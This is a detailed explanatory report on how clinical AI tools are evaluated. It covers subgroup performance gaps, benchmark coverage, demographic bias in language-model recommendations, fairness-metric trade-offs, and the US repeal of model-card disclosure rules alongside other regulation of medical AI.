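All these comparisons depend on records of patients' race, age or sex. A tool may also fail on a group that the records don't label, such as patients with a particular implant. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tested a way to find such groups.

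Researchers trained a classifier to detect an enlarged heart, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records. They ran a general image model, not specialised for medicine, on each X-ray to produce a list of numbers describing its appearance. They then used a clustering program to sort the images into 15 groups based on those numbers and the classifier's scores, without information about the patient or the correct diagnosis. They fitted the groups on one set of images and measured the classifier's performance on another set of 22,281. Because they were testing many groups at once, they set a stricter standard for statistical significance.

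| | Groups from patient and scan records | Groups found by clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.98 |
| AUROC | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

Bissoto and colleagues conclude that clustering exposes larger performance gaps than ordinary subgroup analysis. But the comparison favours clustering, because the clustering program used the classifier's scores to form the groups. In the least accurate group, the classifier labelled nearly every image as showing an enlarged heart, which gave a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02. Sorting images by the classifier's answers would produce a group like that with any imperfect classifier. A more useful finding was that the classifier detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts in a group of mostly men with a high body mass index.

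A cluster may have no medical meaning, so the researchers looked for recorded characteristics that were much more common inside each group than outside it. The direction of the X-ray and the presence of tubes or other devices explained the groups better than race or sex did. To test the program on a known fault, they also added a bright line and a hospital tag to X-rays, mostly those of ill patients, so that a new classifier would learn to rely on these markings. The program had no information about the markings, but it separated the images with neither marking, either one, or both.

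The third check tested whether improving the classifier's performance on a group also fixed the suspected cause of its errors. One of the worst groups contained many images with pacemakers, so the team retrained the classifier to do better on that group. In a test on 200 images with pacemaker annotations, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With so few images, the gain could be due to chance.

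Nothing in the records explained the classifier's performance in some groups. Two of these groups had similar profiles, yet the classifier's sensitivity differed between them by 24 percentage points. A hospital could still send images from a badly served group to a radiologist while specialists look for the cause. It could also try the method on a commercial product, because forming the groups requires only the images and the tool's scores, but it would need confirmed diagnoses to measure the failures. Bissoto and colleagues studied one research classifier and one condition, so how often the method would find real faults in installed tools is unknown.

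### Who is in the benchmark questions

Tests of language models can leave out a patient group. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) examined 18,707 consumer health questions from six public benchmarks. They used the language model GPT-5.2 to label each question by age group, topic, language and other features. In a sample of 80 questions, two physicians judged its labels reasonable in 97% of cases.

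| Feature of the question | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a patient over 65 | 861 | 4.6% |
| Concerns a child | 1,190 | 6.4% |
| Not in English | about 670 | 3.6% |
| Concerns malaria | 39 | 0.21% |
| Concerns tuberculosis | 25 | 0.13% |
| Mentions suicidal thoughts | 73 | 0.39% |

Questions about managing chronic disease made up 5.5% of the total, though chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to US doctors' offices. Of the 73 questions that mentioned suicidal thoughts, 62 were forum posts and only nine came from the benchmarks that include conversations or wearable data. A developer could report a high benchmark score for a mental health chatbot that had been tested on almost no crisis conversations.

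The age figures probably exaggerate the shortage of older people. Rajkomar and colleagues inferred age from cues in the question, so a 70-year-old who asked about ibuprofen without giving an age would count as an ordinary adult. Visits to doctors are also an imperfect guide to who asks a chatbot for advice.

Rajkomar and colleagues state that a shortage of questions is not evidence that models do worse for these groups. A developer that ran all six benchmarks could already report its model's accuracy on the 861 questions about older people. If the model answered 85% of them correctly, the margin of error would be only about two and a half percentage points. At the same accuracy on the 25 questions about tuberculosis, the margin would be about 14 points, so someone would have to write more questions before a developer could report a reasonably precise figure.

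### The same case with a different patient

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* by Mahmud Omar and colleagues. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's stated background, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

The models recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for patients described as having a high income, and more often advised no further testing for those described as having a low income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for cases labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, and that the pattern held for all nine models.

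Accounts of the study differ on how often the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups. *AI health literacy* reports a rate about six to seven times that for other groups. TechTarget reports that the models recommended the assessments six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated for some of those subgroups. The study could support both claims, because Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) describes comparisons with physicians' judgements and with cases that had no label. Neither ratio gives the share of patients affected, which could be small if the models seldom recommend such assessments. Mount Sinai describes the models as changing their decisions "occasionally".

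Case mix can't explain these differences because the clinical details were identical. But a changed recommendation is not always wrong. A doctor might reasonably keep an unhoused patient in hospital longer because recovering on the street is dangerous. It is much harder to think of a medical reason for income to affect who gets a CT scan.

UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that instructions in the prompt reduced bias in only 67% of GPT-4o's cases. Newer models have replaced the nine in the study, so its rates are a poor guide to current products. A hospital can repeat the method cheaply by running a few hundred of its own cases through a product and varying the patients' backgrounds. The results may depend on the task, as they did in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 test of three Chinese models. One of them, Qwen, recommended transfer more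 often for uninsured patients and suggested less need for pain medication in women.

### Which measure to make equal

Fairness between groups can mean several things, and a tool can look worse for a group on one measure and better on another. Bissoto and colleagues' X-ray classifier was less accurate for Black patients than for White patients (0.83 against 0.87). But it detected 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients and 43% in White patients, with a higher rate of false alarms for Black patients (a specificity of 0.89 against 0.94).

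When prevalence differs, arithmetic prevents a tool from being equal on everything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the reason, which Chouldechova published in 2017. Rearranging the formula for PPV gives:

false-positive rate = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

If a tool has the same PPV and sensitivity in two groups with different disease prevalence, its false-positive rate must differ between them. In a constructed example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and 10% of group A and 5% of group B have a disease.

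| | Group A | Group B, same error rates | Group B, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Ill patients flagged | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| False alerts | 90 | 95 | 34 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 3.6% |
| PPV | 47% | 30% | 47% |

The tool's alerts are less reliable for group B than for group A, even though its sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same for both. Raising the threshold for group B makes the alerts as reliable as group A's, but the tool then misses 20 of group B's 50 ill patients instead of 10.

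Calibrating a risk score equally well in two patient groups does not make its error rates equal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* simulated 20,000 people in two groups, with prevalences of 50% and 30%, and a score that was calibrated in both. The group with the higher prevalence had a higher false-positive rate. Equalizing sensitivity would usually require different alert thresholds, such as a 10% risk in one group and a 5% risk in the other, so two patients at the same risk could get different care.

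*The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) extends the result to decisions, where groups that are equal on one of three common criteria must differ on the other two, unless the predictor is perfect or trivial. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) replies that demanding exact equality is unreasonable. If evaluators accept small differences, many combinations of error rates remain possible even when prevalence differs between groups by 20 percentage points. This is a useful answer to developers who say that fairness is impossible, although they may not be able to achieve every arithmetically possible combination with real patients and scans.

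Some methods equalize error rates across patient groups by making some predictions worse. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021) notes that developers often reconcile calibration with equal error rates by withholding predictive information for randomly chosen cases. Patients whose predictions become less accurate as a result would have good grounds to object.

Which measure should be equal across patient groups depends on what happens after an alert. Equal sensitivity matters most when no human examines the eye photographs that software clears, because the patients it misses will not be checked again until the next screening. If each alert leads to a biopsy, equal PPV matters more to patients. For a risk score that doctors read against a single threshold, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* favours calibration, since otherwise the same score would mean different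 things for patients in different groups.

The most useful thing an evaluator can request is a four-cell table for each patient group, counting the ill and well patients who were and were not flagged at the threshold the hospital will use. A statement that the tool is fair or a list of AUROCs is not enough. If the tool reports a risk, the evaluator also needs its calibration in each group. The developer should state which measure it tried to make equal across groups, and the hospital should choose its own measure before seeing the results, because a vendor can usually find some measure on which two groups match.

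### Countries outside the test data

A developer's accuracy figure may be correct but untested in the country where a hospital wants to use the tool. In 2015, *Automated Multi-Lesion Detection for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy in Indigenous Health Care* tested retinal software on images from an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health centre in Australia. The software, trained on 1,014 images from São Paulo, detected every image with bright lesions, at a specificity of 88.9%, but only 67% of those with red lesions. A test on bright lesions alone would have missed this weakness.

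Tests in several countries give better evidence. Saleh, Wawrzynski and colleagues (2016), in *An Automated Detection System for Microaneurysms*, used 17,850 images from six countries and reported that their system was effective across racial groups.

Rudnicka and colleagues write that eye-screening software that matches human graders on serious disease can safely be used in screening programmes worldwide. Their patients were ethnically diverse, but all attended one London programme, where staff use approved cameras and drops to widen the pupils. A clinic without the drops could expect more ungradable images, whatever its patients' ethnicity. The study is good evidence that the software can work across ethnic groups, but much weaker evidence that it can work in clinics elsewhere.

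Ethnicity is also a rough label for what affects an image. *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging* proposes measuring pigment from the photograph itself, and notes that fewer than 20% of public retinal image collections include characteristics such as age, sex or ethnicity. Some hospitals can't check a tool's performance by ethnicity because German rules do not routinely permit collecting it, according to *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, a test of two eye products at a German clinic. A method like Bissoto and colleagues' might still find a group there that a tool serves badly, but doctors might not be able to tell what the patients in that group have in common.

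Diseases differ between countries as well as between patients. A lung-cancer tool tested where tuberculosis is rare could mistake old tuberculosis scars for tumours in places where such scars are common. For a chatbot, the main gap in testing may be language, since the six benchmarks contain only about 670 questions for all languages other than English.

A hospital in a country not represented in the developer's data can check the tool with a silent run on its own patients. Until someone does this, the hospital should treat the tool's accuracy there as unknown, even if the developer's intended use covers all adults.

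## Disclosure rules and who does the checking

A hospital can compare a tool with its description only if the developer has provided one. Laws in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union require developers to disclose certain facts about medical AI. They have much weaker rules on who must test whether those facts hold for a particular hospital's patients.

### The American model-card rule

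Since January 2025, US companies that sell federally certified health-record software have had to describe the predictive tools that come with it. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. In 2021, 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians had certified software, according to ASTP/ONC (2025), the federal office that runs the scheme. The office has since returned to its older name, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC).

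HTI-1, the rule that created the disclosure duty, lists 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule's repeal, these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also have to manage the risks of these tools.

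According to ONC's guide to the disclosure requirement, *Decision support interventions*, a company that supplies a predictive tool as part of a certified product must disclose the required attributes, even if somebody else developed the tool. A hospital that builds its own model, or buys one separately and connects it, would not normally get a card under this rule.

The list would fill many of the gaps that auditors found in FDA files and on product pages, such as the make-up of the training data. But the developer writes the card, and HTI-1 did not require anyone else to test the figures. A developer with no external validation results could mark them as unavailable and still comply.

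### The repeal

ONC released the HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, it removes the requirements for predictive tools to display source attributes and keep them current, along with the risk-management requirements, including audits of how developers monitor drift. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the federal audit office, GAO. Developers must therefore still provide the cards in early December, although few are likely to improve a card that will be optional within weeks.

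ONC expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, the present value of $108.1 million a year in perpetuity. The rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven, so this figure is not an estimate of what the cards cost.

ONC gave its reasons, some of them political, when it proposed the change in December 2025. A presidential order of January 2025 had told agencies to review actions taken under an earlier order on AI safety, which the president had revoked. ONC acknowledged that it had proposed the cards more than six months before the earlier order, but considered the aims of the cards and the order similar.

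The other reasons were practical. Developers had told ONC that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards. ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator has accessed, recorded, or modified" a source attribute, or that any hospital had dropped or tested an algorithm because of one. Developers also complained about the cost, and about requirements that did not apply to other companies selling similar AI.

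ONC forecast that HTI-1 would save up to $3 billion over ten years through better sepsis prediction alone, because hospitals that could see how models performed would choose more accurate ones. By 2025, ONC saw no sign of these savings.

That forecast was probably too optimistic about what a card could do. Epic's accuracy claim for version 1 of its sepsis model could be met under one definition of sepsis, so a card repeating the claim would have made the model look good. Many organisations were still using that version seven months after the cards arrived.

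### Whether anybody read the cards

ONC had no measurement of how often people opened the cards. Elsewhere in the same proposal, it did use developers' own counts, including 66 million medications reconciled by Epic's customers, to argue that hospitals rely on a function for reconciling patients' records. Its source for the claim that clinicians lack time for the cards is a letter from the EHR Association, the trade body of the companies that have to produce them. The association wrote the letter in April 2025, about three months after the requirement began.

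Counting how often clinicians open the cards may also be the wrong way to judge their usefulness. The regulation, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), requires software to let "a limited set of identified users" activate decision-support tools. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 clinicians and 20 predictive tools, and a committee of ten people decides which tools to switch on. If each member reads each card once, the cards will be opened only 200 times, which is very little compared with the clinicians' daily activity, but they will have informed every decision about whether to switch on a tool.

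The critics' evidence is indirect too. California Department of Justice (2026) opposed the repeal in a letter that draws on its own inquiry into how hospitals deal with bias in commercial software. Many hospitals told the department that they relied on the vendor's assessment that a tool was unbiased and knew little about how vendors built their models. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking the effect. The inquiry began in August 2022, more than two years before the first cards appeared, so the hospitals' answers are better evidence that they needed information than that the cards provided it.

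The department also cites a survey of more than 150 members of CHAI, which promotes its own model card. About 90% rated transparency about AI as important, but the survey did not record what they had read. CHAI has also introduced its card in 36 health systems, which is better evidence of demand but does not show that the card changed any decision.

Hospital committees could settle much of this by publishing how many tools they had rejected, restricted or tested after reading a card.

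### What a card can reveal

Some faults are easier to find in a description than in a local test. The California letter describes a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because Black patients had less access to care, they tended to cost less and so got lower scores than equally ill White patients. A hospital that tested how well the algorithm predicted costs could have found it accurate, but a description stating that it predicted costs would have given a careful reader a clue to the problem.

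Other faults arise from what staff do with a prediction. The letter also describes an algorithm at the University of California San Francisco that predicted which patients were likely to miss appointments. Staff used the predictions to double-book appointments, and poorer and marginalised patients were double-booked more often. A card might have listed the inputs that caused this, but only someone checking the appointment book could have found out how often it happened.

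### Who takes over the checking

A large majority of commenters opposed the proposal to remove the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that the cards' real readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement.

Commenters had more success with privacy and security. ONC had planned to drop all 13 of those criteria but kept them after providers objected that they would otherwise have to verify the features themselves. Small and rural providers were the most worried, because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract.

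*HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (2026), from the Free Markets Report, an investor newsletter that favours the new rule, presents the two decisions as consistent. It argues that the government still guarantees what buyers cannot easily verify and lets the market decide how vendors explain their AI. But much of a model card is also hard to verify. A hospital can measure a tool's accuracy on its own patients, but their records don't show whose data the developer used for training, which cases the developer excluded or who funded the work.

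ONC also argues that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. But many decision-support tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's device review, and the discrimination rule puts the duty on hospitals and other providers. Under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, they must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs. The California department argues that identifying these tools will be much harder without cards.

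The developers' complaint about uneven treatment is fair, but it is as much a reason to extend the duty to their competitors as to end it. ONC replied that it has no legal power over those companies. The California department called the result a "lowest common denominator" approach. When the final rule came out, the EHR Association (2026) welcomed it in general terms and did not mention the cards.

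Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update. A large hospital network can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may not be able to, for the same reason ONC kept the privacy criteria.

### Rules for medical devices

The FDA reviews the developer's evidence before sale for tools that count as medical devices. After sale, the developer does most of the checking. The agency's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that labelling describe a tool's data, performance and limits, but guidance does not bind companies.

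The FDA also lets developers get future updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The developer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the agency accepts the plan, the developer can release those changes without a new application. This suits software that improves often, but a hospital may then receive a version that the agency has not examined individually. That is a risk because an update can change what a given score means even as it raises AUROC, as happened with the tuberculosis products described earlier.

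In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift. The request did not add any requirements. Developers already have to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but when a device misses a brain bleed, the error can easily look like the radiologist's mistake. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing the fault first.

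Human oversight can also weaken after a tool is sold, as participants in the UK regulator's AI Airlock workshop warned. In a hypothetical example, a note-writing tool makes a serious error in 10 of every 100 notes, and clinicians catch nine of them, leaving one. An update cuts the errors to four, but clinicians have come to trust the tool and catch only two, leaving two. The developer can truthfully advertise that it has more than halved the error rate, even though twice as many errors now reach patients' records.

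Monitoring has to include how often clinicians correct the software, as well as how the software itself performs. Since June 2025, companies that sell medical devices in Great Britain have had stronger duties to collect and act on information about how their products perform after sale. For a note-writing tool, though, much of that information belongs to the hospital.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed disclosure duty. Developers of high-risk systems, which include most medical AI that needs an outside assessment before sale, must supply instructions for use that state the accuracy they measured, known circumstances that could affect it, the human oversight the system needs and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. Hospitals must follow the instructions, monitor the system and tell the developer about risks. The EU has postponed these duties until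 December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, hospitals can rely on the existing medical device regulation, which forbids labelling and advertising that mislead users about what a device does but does not require the same breakdown of accuracy.

| Rule | What the developer must disclose | Who checks the tool in use |
|---|---|---|
| US certified record software, until 28 December 2026 | 31 attributes of each predictive tool it supplies | The developer, through its own risk management |
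| US certified record software, after that date | No model card | Whoever the contract names, otherwise the hospital |
| US medical devices | Labelling, plus a public summary for most cleared devices | The developer, which must report serious harm |
| US rule against discrimination | Nothing | The hospital, for tools that use protected characteristics |
| Medical devices in Great Britain | Instructions for use | The developer, through surveillance after sale |
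| EU high-risk AI, postponed | Accuracy, limits and oversight | The developer and the hospital |

None of these rules requires an independent body to measure a tool's accuracy at the hospital that installs it.

### Which hospitals test their tools

Many hospitals had not tested their tools even before the repeal. Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey answered by 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the supplier of their health record system. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias.

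Hospitals were more likely to test if they developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. The hospitals least likely to test therefore probably had the least money and the weakest position in contract negotiations. The survey predates the cards, so practice may have changed. It also relied on hospitals' own accounts, and "tested for accuracy" could mean anything from a silent run with thousands of patients to a quick look at a few dozen charts.

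### Penalties for false claims

Regulators can punish a false description, but they first have to establish what the developer claimed. In 2024, the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which was accused of making false claims to healthcare providers. The company, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000.

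That claim is very hard to test. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, a reviewer would have to read about 300,000 summaries to have a 95% chance of finding one severe error. A hospital producing 1,000 summaries a day would take about 300 days to produce that many. The result would also depend on what counted as severe.

Pieces did not admit wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed to explain how it defined and calculated any such figures it advertised, or to have an independent auditor confirm them. This requirement may be more useful to buyers than a fine, because they can test a figure once it is defined. But the settlement binds only one company, and an attorney general cannot examine every product page.

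A government that pays for a tool can check it more directly. Nonalgorithmic describes records about WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the pilot's six vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. It did not announce the demands publicly.

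In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review of the rest raised the total to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the software had not. The software may have been meant to approve only clear cases and leave the rest to people, so these approvals are not necessarily corrections of its errors. Public figures on what both the software and its reviewers did are rare for tools that hospitals buy.

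### Four proposals for better checking

Obermeyer, who led the study of the cost-based algorithm, has argued in testimony to Congress for public tests on data that developers have never seen. Buyers could then compare products without relying on the vendors' figures. The comparison of eye-screening products in north-east London shows that such a test can work. The main objection is that vendors may not take part, as most of those invited to the London comparison did not. Compulsory tests would need a new law and an organisation to replace the data regularly, because vendors that could submit repeatedly would gradually learn what the test contained.

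Abulibdeh and colleagues, who found that few devices had trials of patient outcomes, favour evidence in stages. Under such a scheme, a developer might start selling a tool based on accuracy tests. It would then have to provide results from live use and, if the tool's errors could do serious harm, later evidence that it benefits patients. Small companies could earn money while they collected the evidence. But if the later evidence never arrives, a regulator will hesitate to withdraw a tool that hundreds of hospitals may already rely on. The developer may also have replaced the version under study.

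A third option is to leave the checking to each hospital. Only a local test can find a problem such as the image files that made a kidney model useless in its silent run, and it is the only one of the four options that covers the hospital's own thresholds and staff. But small hospitals see too few ill patients to measure a tool's accuracy precisely. A hospital with 1,000 eligible patients a year, 1% of them ill, would see ten cases, and a tool with a true sensitivity of 90% could by chance find only seven. Patients at small hospitals would therefore get the least protection, even if every hospital had someone able to do the analysis.

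Shared testing services would spread the cost. Twenty such hospitals could pool their patients to get 200 cases, enough for a fairly precise estimate. One team could write the protocol, check the diagnoses and repeat the test after each update.

The main objection to pooling results is that it can hide a failure at one site. If the tool found nine of ten cases at each of 19 hospitals and only two of ten at the twentieth, its overall sensitivity would still be 86.5%. A service would have to report each hospital's results and investigate outliers, but with ten cases per site, these would be hard to distinguish from chance. It would also need funding from someone other than the vendors whose products it tests. A sensible compromise is for the service to measure accuracy across the group while each hospital checks things that don't require many ill patients, such as whether scans reach the software,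 how many patients it flags and whether staff act on the alerts.
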